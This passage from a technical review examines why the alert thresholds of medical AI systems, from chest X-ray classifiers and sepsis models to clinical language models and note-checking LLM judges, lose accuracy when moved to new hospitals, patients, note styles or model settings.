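Larger failures have since appeared in chest X-ray models. In *Cross-dataset transportability of pediatric chest X-ray deep learning across three countries*, Nazim-E-Alam (2026) trained a pneumonia classifier on radiographs of children from Guangzhou, China, and applied it with the same threshold to children's radiographs from Bangladesh and Vietnam.

| | Guangzhou | Bangladesh | Vietnam |
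|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.976 | 0.798 | 0.742 |
| Sensitivity at the frozen threshold | 95.1% | 6.2% | 0% |

The classifier ranked children less accurately abroad, but its AUROC of 0.798 was too high for poorer ranking alone to explain a sensitivity of 6.2%. Most of the loss came from where the threshold was set. According to *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires*, a summary by the medical-imaging company PYCAD, the threshold was 0.9999728, the strictest value that still caught at least 90% of cases in the Guangzhou tuning data. The model would not have flagged a child to whom it gave a 99.99% probability of pneumonia. This worked in Guangzhou because the model gave most children with pneumonia even higher probabilities, but in the other two countries, slightly lower scores were enough to fall below the threshold.

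After seeing the failure, Nazim-E-Alam chose a looser threshold, also from the Guangzhou data. This raised sensitivity to 69.0% in Bangladesh and 15.9% in Vietnam, so the extreme cut-off explains much of the failure in Bangladesh but little of it in Vietnam. Refitting with a small number of Bangladeshi labels recovered most of the sensitivity there but produced many more false alarms.

Even the AUROC of 0.798 may overstate how well the classifier detects pneumonia. Given only the background of the Bangladeshi images, it still separated pneumonia from normal with an AUROC of 0.719. Something outside the lungs, such as how staff positioned the children or processed the images, must differ between sick and healthy children in that collection, and a hospital elsewhere could not rely on that difference.

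A threshold chosen on the Guangzhou data can also be unreliable at the same hospital. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) notes that the official validation set in the widely used public collection of these radiographs has 16 images, eight with pneumonia and eight without. If developers set the threshold at the lowest score among the eight pneumonia images, they measure a sensitivity of 100%. The expected sensitivity on other children from the same hospital is 8/9, or 89%, with a one-in-ten chance that it is below 75%.

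Choosing a threshold carefully does not prevent this sort of failure. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* describes how developers set the threshold for the chest X-ray model that missed almost all oedema at a new hospital. They found the best threshold in each of 25 resamples of the validation data and used the median. They had also varied the brightness and contrast of the training images by up to 15%. Resampling makes a threshold less dependent on chance, but all 25 samples came from the same validation data, so they contained no information about how scores would change elsewhere.

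A deferral threshold can also be set so that a system decides only when it is nearly certain. *TAM-Chain* (Pham Ngoc, 2026) describes a system for thyroid cytology, the examination of cells drawn from a thyroid nodule through a fine needle. The system classifies each sample as benign, suspicious or malignant, using up to three magnifications. At each magnification it computes the entropy of its answer, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1.585 bits when the three are equally likely. The system decides the case itself if the entropy falls below a threshold, and a pathologist decides if the entropy stays above it at all three magnifications.

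Pham Ngoc chose the highest threshold at which the system missed no suspicious or malignant sample among 236 validation cases. The threshold was 0.0010 bits, so the system decided a sample only if the model gave one class a probability above 99.99%. On 235 other cases from the same hospital, the system decided 55% and missed no suspicious or malignant samples. On 1,015 patients at another hospital, it decided only 33%, yet it called 3.83% of suspicious or malignant samples benign (95% confidence interval 1.16% to 7.07%).

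Pham Ngoc presents the rise in referrals, from 45% to 67%, as a safeguard that adapts to unfamiliar data. The safeguard was only partial, because the system also made mistakes on samples about which it was almost certain. The rise also meant about two and a half times as many referrals to pathologists for each case the system decided itself. The published confidence interval for the zero misses at the first hospital runs from 0 to 0 because resampling a group without misses can never produce one, so the result is less certain than it looks. The system decided about 130 of those 235 cases. Even if all 130 had been malignant, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 2.3%, and with fewer malignant samples the limit would be higher.

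### Later patients and a second hospital

Risk models that use structured data such as age and laboratory results do not depend on scanners, but their error rates change too. In *Risk prediction for 12-month post-prostatectomy urinary incontinence to support survivorship care*, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026) predicted which men would still have urinary incontinence a year after prostate surgery. They built the model on patients treated from 2020 to 2023, chose a threshold of 0.128 with Youden's index, and applied both unchanged to patients treated at the same centre from 2024 to mid-2025. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predicted which thyroid cancers would stop responding to radioactive iodine. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, at a hospital in Nanjing and tested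 it with a threshold of 0.245 at a second hospital in the same province.

| | Incontinence, original patients | Incontinence, later patients | Thyroid cancer, first hospital | Thyroid cancer, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients (with the outcome) | 726 (51) | 465 (38) | 90 (14) | 122 (18) |
| AUROC | 0.913 | 0.836 | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Sensitivity | 0.824 | 0.500 | 0.643 | 0.778 |
| Specificity | 0.877 | 0.913 | 0.974 | 0.798 |
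| PPV | 0.336 | 0.339 | 0.818 | 0.400 |

The incontinence model went from missing 9 of 51 cases to missing 19 of 38. A centre that monitored only accuracy and PPV would have concluded that the threshold was working, because PPV was unchanged and accuracy rose slightly, from 87.3% to 88.0%. Accuracy rose because most men did not have the outcome and the model correctly classified more of them.

The model underestimated the risk for later patients, predicting an average of 5.9% when 8.2% became incontinent. Tang and colleagues estimated the average gap at 0.445 in log-odds, so a score of about 0.086 in the later group corresponded to the risk that 0.128 was supposed to represent. They do not know why the risk had risen. Surgeons were using robots more often (82% of operations, up from 73%) and had changed how often they spared the nerves, but sparing both sets of nerves had become slightly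 more common, which should have lowered the risk.

The true fall in sensitivity is probably smaller than the reported one. Tang and colleagues chose the threshold and measured its sensitivity of 0.824 on the same predictions, which tends to inflate the estimate. The later figure is based on 38 cases, so its confidence interval is wide (0.333 to 0.667), but that interval still lies entirely below the original one, which starts at 0.710. They calculated that a model with this many candidate predictors needed about 3,044 patients, over four times as many as they had.

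The thyroid cancer model ranked patients as well at the second hospital as at the first, and the outcome was equally common (about 15%), but false alarms rose from 2 of 76 patients to 21 of 104. One likely reason is that a mutation in the promoter of the TERT gene, which strongly raises the model's predicted risk, was more common at the second hospital (23.8% of patients) than in the training data (7.5%). Specificity fell for all six algorithms that Tan and colleagues tried, from between 0.947 and 0.974 to between 0.740 and 0.798, so a different algorithm would not have avoided the problem.

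Tan and colleagues report a calibration slope of 0.304 at the second hospital. The slope is 1 when predicted risks are as spread out as the real ones, and 0.304 means that differences between patients' predicted risks, in log-odds, were about three times too large. The slope was already 0.366 at the first hospital, so the new hospital was not the main cause. The average error did change direction, however. In the model's high-risk group at the first hospital, the average predicted risk was 41%, and 75% of patients had the outcome. At the second hospital, the average prediction was 68%, and 37% had the outcome. A hospital could not have corrected for this change with figures from Nanjing.

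### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. A 2021 validation in admitted patients found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% at standard alert thresholds. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites this result as a reason to test the model in more places. In 2022 Epic released a second version that uses different methods and that each hospital can fine-tune on its own records.

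In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had fine-tuned it. The model scores patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. At each site, they found the score at which it would catch 60% of sepsis cases before onset.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
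|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV at that score | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37, while Emory would have sent more false alerts than it needed to with a threshold of 14. Sepsis rates do not explain the differences in thresholds, since Oregon had the highest rate and a threshold in the middle of the range. Length of stay may explain part of the difference in specificity, because a patient scored 93 times has more chances to cross the threshold by mistake than one scored 11 times. Specificity was lowest at the two sites with the most scores per patient.

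The second version was better than the first at every site. On the same patients, the first had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV of at most 0.14. But a sensitivity of 60% overstates the share of all sepsis patients the second version would detect. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases, and if they count as missed, the model caught about 42%.

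Wong and colleagues fixed sensitivity and let the threshold vary, which shows how much the right threshold varies but not what happens when a hospital uses the wrong one. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*, a 2025 comparison on public and private data from several countries, also focuses on specificity at 95% sensitivity. It lists the transfer of fixed thresholds as something prospective studies should still assess.

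Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version at a fixed threshold of 25, the score Epic recommends for a first evaluation. They ran it without local fine-tuning at three hospitals near Boston, and clinicians did not see the results. Over 31,951 hospitalizations, sensitivity was 62% and specificity 87.6%, with about six false alerts for each correct one, but these averages combined very different operating points.

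| Age | Sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 15.6% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 13.7% |

A hospital with mostly elderly patients should therefore expect far more false alarms at a score of 25 than the overall figures suggest, even if its patients are just like Boston patients of the same age.

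The error rates also depend on what counts as one prediction. The figures above use one score per hospitalization, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for other patients. When Tuttle and colleagues checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each correct one. Hospitals that compare their own alert counts with a published PPV can easily mistake this difference in counting for a shift in their patients.

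### Thresholds that held

Some thresholds do transfer. COMPOSER-LLM, the sepsis system in San Diego, performed similarly in live use and on past records. Both tests covered the same two emergency departments, and sepsis was about as frequent in each test. In the thyroid cancer study, Tan and colleagues also defined a low-risk group, using a cut-off of practically zero predicted risk. None of the 66 patients in that group at the second hospital had the outcome, but with so few patients the true rate could be as high as 5.4%.

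The same model's threshold of 0.245 produced ten times as many false alarms at that hospital. The two results are consistent because scores there were too high on average. Inflated scores push patients without the outcome over an alert threshold, but they rarely leave a patient with the outcome in the lowest group. Similarly, at the vendor's threshold, Mia caught 98.3% of cancers in Scotland but recalled almost half of all women. Whether a threshold has transferred can therefore depend on which error matters for the decision, false alarms or missed cases.

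The evidence on moving adult chest X-ray systems to children is mixed. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, applied a commercial tool for adults to 958 radiographs of children at the adult threshold, and report an AUROC of 0.94. That is good evidence that the tool ranks children's images well, but not that the adult threshold suits them. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, trained eight image models on adult radiographs and found that even the ranking was worse for children, with average AUROC falling from about 0.92 on adults to about 0.78 on children. The two studies tested for different findings on different images, so their results don't contradict each other, but a hospital that plans to use an adult system for children cannot assume it will rank their images as well as the commercial tool did.

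### What the published record leaves out

In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) reviewed 171 studies of AI systems that had regulatory approval or were in clinical use, covering 209,772 patients. Systems tested in the country or city where they were developed had an average accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 77.3% for clinicians on the same cases. Elsewhere, the systems averaged 74.1% and the clinicians 76.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

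Clinicians' accuracy was about the same in both groups of studies, which makes it less likely that the cases elsewhere were harder. But accuracy reflects both ranking and the choice of threshold, so the review's results cannot show which was at fault. The lack of a significant difference elsewhere also does not prove that the systems matched clinicians. Chen and colleagues argue that systems that perform at a clinician's level could still help places with few specialists, but warn that matching overworked clinicians with poor equipment may be a low standard.

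Publication could bias these figures in either direction. A developer whose threshold fails at a second hospital may decide not to publish, but independent researchers may find a dramatic failure easier to publish than a threshold that worked. Chen and colleagues suspect that studies from poorer countries report successes selectively, and they note that their review omits systems in use that have no published evaluation. They excluded 339 of the 510 eligible studies for incomplete data on patients or performance. Their search ended in January 2024, and most of the systems they reviewed were specialised devices, so the results provide little evidence about language models.

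## Clinical language models on unfamiliar notes and patients

Changes in patients or instruments can affect a risk model that uses laboratory values, and a language model that reads notes is also sensitive to who writes them. Doctors differ in how much they write, which abbreviations they use, and whether they type freely or fill in a template. A progress note and a discharge summary describe the same patient in different ways, and specialties and countries have their own conventions. Some clinics now use AI products to draft their notes, and each product has its own style.

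Unfamiliar notes can make a model less accurate in a way that a new threshold cannot fix. They can also shift the model's scores while preserving their ranking, which a new threshold can largely fix. Many studies of text extraction report F1, which can fall in both cases and so does not show which one occurred.

### Accuracy in other hospitals

ClinicLLM is a small language model trained on 7.2 million notes from four hospitals in one New York health system. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned it on admission notes from all four hospitals to predict which patients would return within 30 days, and tested it on new patients from the second half of 2021. They then tuned a separate copy on each hospital's notes alone. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted and observed risk.

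| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes for tuning | 102,275 | 51,545 | 4,502 | 3,451 |
| Readmission rate | 14.8% | 13.7% | 9.7% | 14.4% |
| AUROC, shared model | 0.746 | 0.730 | 0.699 | 0.512 |
| Calibration error, shared model | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| AUROC, local model | 0.740 | 0.732 | 0.716 | 0.572 |
| Calibration error, local model | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

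Hospital 4 had almost the same readmission rate as Hospital 1, but the shared model did little better than guessing at Hospital 4. The small number of notes from Hospital 4 cannot be the whole explanation, because the model reached an AUROC of 0.709 there on notes from the training period. Either something changed at the hospital in 2021, or the earlier result was too high. The earlier test notes were drawn at random, so some of those patients may also have had notes in the training data.

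Checking for unusual text would not have given a warning, because the later patients' notes had similar perplexity at all four hospitals, between 2.97 and 3.07. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is for a model.

ClinicLLM also performed worse for older and sicker patients. AUROC was 0.808 for patients aged 18 to 35 and 0.648 for those over 60, and it fell from 0.748 for patients with few other illnesses to 0.581 for those with the most. Rahman and colleagues also name note length as a factor, but the evidence for this is weaker because it comes from an analysis of what distinguishes four groups of similar notes, not what distinguishes right predictions from wrong ones. Note length could still plausibly matter, since ClinicLLM reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the admission notes averaged about 1,200 words, so it processed less than half of a typical note.

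Local tuning improved calibration more than ranking. At Hospital 3, calibration error dropped from 0.27 to 0.08, while AUROC rose only from 0.699 to 0.716. A hospital like this could probably have gained much of the benefit by recalibrating the shared model instead. At Hospital 4, even the locally tuned model ranked patients too poorly to be useful at any threshold.

Models can lose more performance on notes from another country. Researchers in 2026 tuned medical language models on public datasets, then tested them on notes from a Pakistani record system covering 8.2 million patients. F1 for finding medical concepts fell by at least 15%. In question answering, scores for word overlap with the reference answers fell by at least 35%. Tuning on local notes raised F1 by 7.5% to 15% and the overlap scores by 27% to 53%. Without any local tuning, GPT-3.5, a general model, did 3% to 17% better on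 the Pakistani notes than on the public ones, so only the models specialised in one kind of note got worse. All of these models are now old, and correct answers in unexpected words also lower overlap scores, so the figures are a poor guide to how much performance a current model would lose.

A change in the type of note can lower a model's performance, even within one language. Aramaki (2025), in *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems*, tuned two models to mark disease names in published Japanese case reports and then tested them on progress notes. F1 fell from 78.4 to 69.8 for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, and from 73.7 to 59.8 for BERT, an older and much smaller model. Llama reached 81.9 on the progress notes after training on other progress notes, so they were not harder in themselves.

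Ten physicians each wrote up the same ten invented cases in their own style, so Aramaki could separate the effect of the writer from that of the disease. Llama's accuracy varied little between physicians and more between cases, so unfamiliar diseases were a bigger problem for it than unfamiliar writing. GPT-4o, which Aramaki did not tune, lost only 1.8 points on the new notes. That small loss is not a reason to prefer it, because it was inaccurate to begin with, at 49.5.

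### Where accuracy carried over

Overall accuracy hardly changed in the largest of these comparisons by number of sites. *Hazard-aware adaptations bridge the generalization gap in large language models* reports how well a language model extracted smoking history from notes at more than 100 sites of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and from MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. After the researchers studied the model's errors and revised the prompt, F1 averaged over the answer categories was 0.86 at the VA and 0.85 on MIMIC-III.

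These figures are nearly equal, but the errors behind them differed. VA notes contained more template text, and the model made more template errors on them. This is a difference in case mix, which a hospital could anticipate by counting its templates. Other errors arose when the task's rules conflicted with what the model had learned in pretraining. These conflicts were about equally common in both collections but caused more errors at the institution for which nobody had adapted the prompt. Only the errors from these conflicts are a failure to generalise, and the overall F1 does not reveal that failure.

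The revised system also identified 59% of the veterans who later developed lung cancer as eligible for screening, compared with 8% for the VA's current tools. These figures are sensitivities, and the system's value also depends on how many veterans without cancer it would send for a scan.

Lang1, a family of models that researchers at New York University (NYU) trained on their own hospitals' notes and on web text, also transferred to MIMIC-III. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned the one-billion-parameter version to predict readmission. The model tuned on NYU patients had an AUROC of 0.77 on NYU patients and 0.664 (±0.014) on MIMIC-III, where a copy tuned on MIMIC-III itself reached 0.677 (±0.014).

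The model therefore scored about eleven points lower in Boston, and training on Boston patients would have recovered about one of them. Most of the loss came from the Boston data, which may be harder to predict from, rather than from training at the wrong hospital. Without the comparison model, a hospital could easily have spent money on local tuning that would have recovered little of the loss. Llama 3.2, a general model of the same size, did better on MIMIC-III after tuning on NYU patients (0.608) than after tuning on MIMIC-III (0.583). NYU had more labelled patients, and the advantage disappeared when Jiang and colleagues cut the NYU data to the same size.

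A hospital may also want to know whether the best model elsewhere will be the best one for its own notes. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Cross-Site Stability of Embedding Model Rankings for Known-Item Retrieval From Clinical Notes*, examined this with notes from Boston and San Francisco for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a system can search a record for similar passages. Among the eight models designed for search, the rank correlation between the two cities (Kendall's τ) was 0.86 for discharge summaries and 0.71 for imaging reports. This means that about 26 of the 28 possible pairs of models kept their order for discharge summaries, and about 24 did for imaging reports.

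The type of note accounted for 54% of the variation in search quality, the choice of model for 33%, and the hospital for 0.5%. The hospital's share rose to 16% with another method of scoring long notes, so its small effect is uncertain. Choosing the model that was best in the other city did not lower the score for imaging reports, but it lowered the score for discharge summaries by up to about 12% of what was achievable.

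Model rankings can stay the same between hospitals even if every model's error rates change. A stable ranking, like a stable AUROC, doesn't show that a threshold will transfer. Lang1's results on MIMIC-III are also AUROCs, so they don't show whether a readmission threshold set in New York would flag the right number of patients in Boston.

### Judges that check AI-written notes

The most detailed evidence on shifted decision thresholds concerns AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from consultations. Because doctors have little time to check every draft, companies use a second language model as a judge to check the note against the transcript and flag errors. To test such judges, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, corrected notes until each contained every fact on a list drawn from the transcript, and then removed, added or changed one fact.

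The judges found invented or altered facts far more easily than missing ones. Each of eight judge designs gave a score or verdict to a flawed note and to its clean version. When the flaw was invented or altered content, the judges rated the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting each tie as half. For omissions, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where 50% is chance. A judge can compare an invented fact with the transcript, but an omission leaves no sentence in the note to check. The AUROC for omissions was at most 0.575, so moving the threshold could not have solved this.

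Two other designs worked better because they first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The first is a pipeline that grades the severity of each fact and flags the note if a critical fact is missing. The second is a single prompt, written by an automatic optimiser, that scores the note from 0 to 10. Fox and colleagues ran this prompt three times on 47 clean notes that the optimiser had never used. Between 96% and 98% of the notes scored 10, so the researchers decided to flag any note that scored lower.

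They then applied the judges to real scribe output from their companion study, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). In that study, three commercial scribes wrote 565 notes on the same 142 consultations, which were recorded or scripted and involved no real patients. An AI model proposed 13,678 possible errors, and a panel of AI models checked the 5,898 that the first model rated important enough to check. The judges read 87 notes in which the panel had confirmed an omission and 174 in which it had confirmed no error at all. The simplest judge in the table scores the whole note eight times and flags it if the average score is below 8.

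| | Whole-note judge | Pipeline | List-and-check prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions caught, constructed notes | 8.3% | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| False alarms, constructed notes | 6.5% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Omissions caught, scribe notes | 29.9% | 51.7% | 85.1% |
| False alarms, scribe notes | 9.8% | 22.4% | 44.2% |

The judges ranked in the same order by omissions caught on both sets of notes, but their order by false alarms changed. The pipeline raised the fewest false alarms on the constructed notes, but on the scribe notes it raised more than twice as many as the whole-note judge. A clinic that had chosen the pipeline to spare its doctors false alarms would not have got the benefit it expected.

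Scribe notes leave out more than the constructed ones. The pipeline checked about 37 facts per note in both sets, but it judged 2.0 of them missing from a typical scribe note and 1.1 from a constructed note. Some of the false alarms on the 174 notes are therefore probably real errors, since the panel was told to reject any error it could reasonably dispute. In a separate experiment on a fifth of the notes, Fox and colleagues changed only this instruction, replacing it with a lenient one, and the share of suspected errors that the reviewing models upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A physician on the research team also examined nine errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and considered all nine genuine. The 44.2% figure is therefore an upper limit on the list-and-check prompt's real false alarm rate. Even so, a clinic that shares the panel's strict standard would see flags on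 almost half of its acceptable notes.

The threshold had worked on the constructed notes only because nearly all the clean ones received the top score. Of the 174 scribe notes, 97 scored 10, 54 scored 9, and 23 scored lower. Flagging only scores below 9 would have cut the false alarm rate from 44.2% to 13.2%, and flagging only scores below 8 would have cut it to 5.2%. When only scores below 8 were flagged, the prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with an omission.

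This is close to the judge's performance on the constructed notes, where it caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms. The similarity suggests that the judge separated good notes from bad ones about as well as before, and that most of the change came from the threshold. The comparison is rough because the 87 notes with an omission contained 284 confirmed errors of all kinds, which gave the judge more than one reason to flag each note. Fox and colleagues also chose the new threshold and measured its errors on the same notes, so it will probably perform somewhat worse on new notes.

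After recalibration, the list-and-check prompt was still better than the whole-note judge, which caught 29.9% of the notes with an omission at almost twice the false alarm rate. No cut-off for the whole-note judge matched the prompt at about 5% false alarms. A cut-off of 7 caught 9.2% of omissions with 1.1% false alarms, while a cut-off of 9 produced 49.4% false alarms. Nobody refitted the pipeline, so how it would rank after recalibration is unknown. Because the pipeline has no single score to adjust, a clinic would have to change which facts count as critical.

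The false alarm rate of the list-and-check prompt at its original threshold also ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. All three wrote up the same consultations, so differences between patients can explain little of this range. A clinic that changes its scribe will probably need a new threshold for the judge, even if its doctors and patients stay the same. To find it, the clinic needs already-checked notes from the new scribe.

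### Suicide-risk screening in real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations between Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support, and users who had agreed to share their data. Clinicians' time determined the threshold in the audit. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash. When a user seems to be at risk of suicide or self-harm, Ash should offer crisis resources such as a helpline. A separate classifier monitors the messages and can display a banner with the same information.

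For the audit, a language model judged every conversation four times. Psychologists read a conversation if enough of the four runs flagged a risk and the classifier had not flagged one. In September 2025, one run was enough. This produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with, so in December the researchers raised the threshold to three runs, using the same model and prompt.

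| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs needed to flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources offered | 3 | 0 |

The share of psychologists' readings that confirmed a risk rose from 16% to 51%. In September, 258 conversations would have met the stricter threshold of three out of four, close to December's 224. The number of flags therefore fell mainly because the threshold rose, not because the users changed. Stamatis and colleagues describe three out of four as a setting that favours catching cases over avoiding false alarms, but raising the threshold from one out of four shifted the balance towards avoiding false alarms.

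To find out what the stricter threshold might miss, they looked at the 318 September conversations with one or two positive runs. None showed Ash failing to offer crisis resources to a user at risk, and all three failures that month had three or four positive runs. This is good evidence that the change hid few failures of the whole system, with an upper limit of about 0.9% of these conversations. It doesn't measure how many users at risk the judge would overlook, because a conversation in which Ash responded well did not count as a failure.

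There is less direct evidence on that point. Psychologists who did not know the judge's verdicts read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found a risk in six. At the threshold of three out of four, the judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. Sensitivity was therefore 100%, but with only six cases the true value could be as low as 54%. Specificity was 99.2%, but the positive predictive value was only 54.5% because so few of the conversations involved a risk.

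Simulated tests were less useful. Ash and all the general chatbots it was compared with scored close to 100% on two of the four published tests that the researchers repeated, which left little for a developer to improve or for a threshold to separate. Real users were less direct than the test prompts. One had agreed on a private code with Ash, in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours for how urgent the feeling was. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but Ash interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. One of the three failures involved an ambiguous use of the abbreviation "SH" at the end of a conversation.

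Over the two months, psychologists confirmed a risk in 80 conversations that the classifier had missed, and Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. Unlike the audit, the tests used Ash's language model alone, without the classifier or the banner, so they could not have exposed a weakness in the classifier.

### When the system itself changes

In Scotland, new software on the mammography machines changed the recall rates of a breast-screening system that had not itself changed. A language model's scores, by contrast, can shift when a setting in the model changes, even if the patients and notes stay the same. Two common settings are quantisation and temperature. Quantisation stores the model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, which slightly alters the raw score of every possible word. The model divides the raw scores by the temperature before converting them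 into probabilities, so a lower temperature gives more extreme probabilities.

For a yes-or-no question, halving the temperature squares the odds. MedGemma, Google's medical model, needed a threshold of 0.005 to recognise normal chest radiographs. If a hospital fitted that threshold at a temperature of 1 and its supplier later changed the temperature to 0.5, an image's probability of 0.05 would fall to 0.0028, from ten times the threshold to below it. The images would keep their order, so the AUROC would not change, and lowering the threshold to 0.000025 would restore the old results. A threshold of 0.5 would not need to change, because odds of one remain one when squared.

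With three or more possible answers, changing the temperature can also change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. For example, halving it leaves an answer at 50% if its only alternative is also at 50%, but raises an answer from 45% to 57% if its two alternatives are at 27.5% each.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured the effect of such changes on eight small models with 12 combinations of quantisation and temperature. They used a conformal method, which returns every answer whose probability passes a threshold, and set the threshold so that the correct answer would be among those returned 90% of the time. The table shows how often the correct answer was included when the models ran with 4-bit weights at a temperature of 0.5, using thresholds chosen either with those settings or with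 one of the other 11 combinations.

| Questions | Same settings | Average of other settings | Worst of other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting text by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth set, which tested commands for mobile phones, the average loss was only a few points. The loss probably varied between sets because the models were wrong more often on some than on others. A low temperature shifts probability towards the answer the model ranks highest. If that answer is wrong, the probability of the correct answer can fall below a threshold chosen at a higher temperature, most often on hard questions. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple rule for predicting the size of the loss, and in some cases a mismatch in temperature made the method include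 the correct answer more often than intended.

They conclude that quantisation and temperature can each cause the problem alone. Their averages do not establish this for quantisation, because the other 11 combinations in every comparison include different temperatures. None of the four sets is medical, and the models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the losses may be larger or smaller in a hospital. But the arithmetic of temperature is the same for any model.

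A single threshold fitted to data from all 12 combinations still included the correct answer only 68.6% of the time on MMLU-Pro, below the 90% target. Fitting a separate threshold for each combination and always using the most permissive one restored the 90% target in nearly every case. It also made the lists of possible answers longer, which in a clinic would mean more cases for a doctor to decide.

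Replacing the model can change the operating point even when the prompt and threshold stay the same. Fox and colleagues tested GPT and Gemini as note-checking judges, giving both the same whole-note prompt and flagging every note that scored 7 or below. The GPT judge caught 4.7% of the notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 5.7% of the clean ones. The Gemini judge caught 19.9%, with 2.1% false alarms. The researchers could not switch off Gemini's reasoning, which may account for some of the improvement. With the list-and-check prompt, the detection rate differed less, at 32.1% on GPT and 34.4% on Gemini, but false alarms rose from 2.1% to 6.4%.

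That prompt's accuracy depended heavily on how much the model could reason before answering. Without a reasoning budget, the GPT version caught only 10.3% of the omissions, with a 9.6% false alarm rate, even at the best available threshold. A supplier that cut the budget to save money would therefore make the judge less accurate, and a new threshold would not restore the lost accuracy.

Hospitals that buy a finished product may not learn about any of these changes. Fox and colleagues had no version number for any of the three scribes, so they could identify the software only by the dates on which it wrote the notes. Without a version number, a clinic whose false alarms suddenly increased would also have difficulty telling whether its notes or the product had changed.

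## Why confidence thresholds fail on harder cases

A clinic can see more errors when its cases get harder, even if the model, settings and note style stay the same. Many language-model systems give an answer only if the model's confidence in it passes a threshold, and otherwise search for more evidence or defer to a clinician. This works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

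Harder cases can make a confidence threshold fail in two ways. In the first, correct answers still tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, but answers at any given confidence level are less likely to be correct. A stricter threshold then helps. In the second, correct and wrong answers have the same distribution of confidence, so no threshold can separate them.

The AUROC distinguishes the two failures when confidence is the score and correctness is the condition. It is then the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. The table shows a hypothetical model that assigns one of three confidence levels to each of its answers to 100 questions.

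| | Validation questions | Harder questions, scale moved | Harder questions, ranking lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.95 | 50 right, 2 wrong | 18 right, 2 wrong | 12 right, 28 wrong |
| Confidence 0.8 | 20 right, 4 wrong | 7 right, 18 wrong | 9 right, 21 wrong |
| Confidence 0.6 | 10 right, 14 wrong | 5 right, 50 wrong | 9 right, 21 wrong |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Wrong among answers kept at 0.8 | 6 of 76 (8%) | 20 of 45 (44%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |
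| Wrong among answers kept at 0.95 | 2 of 52 (4%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

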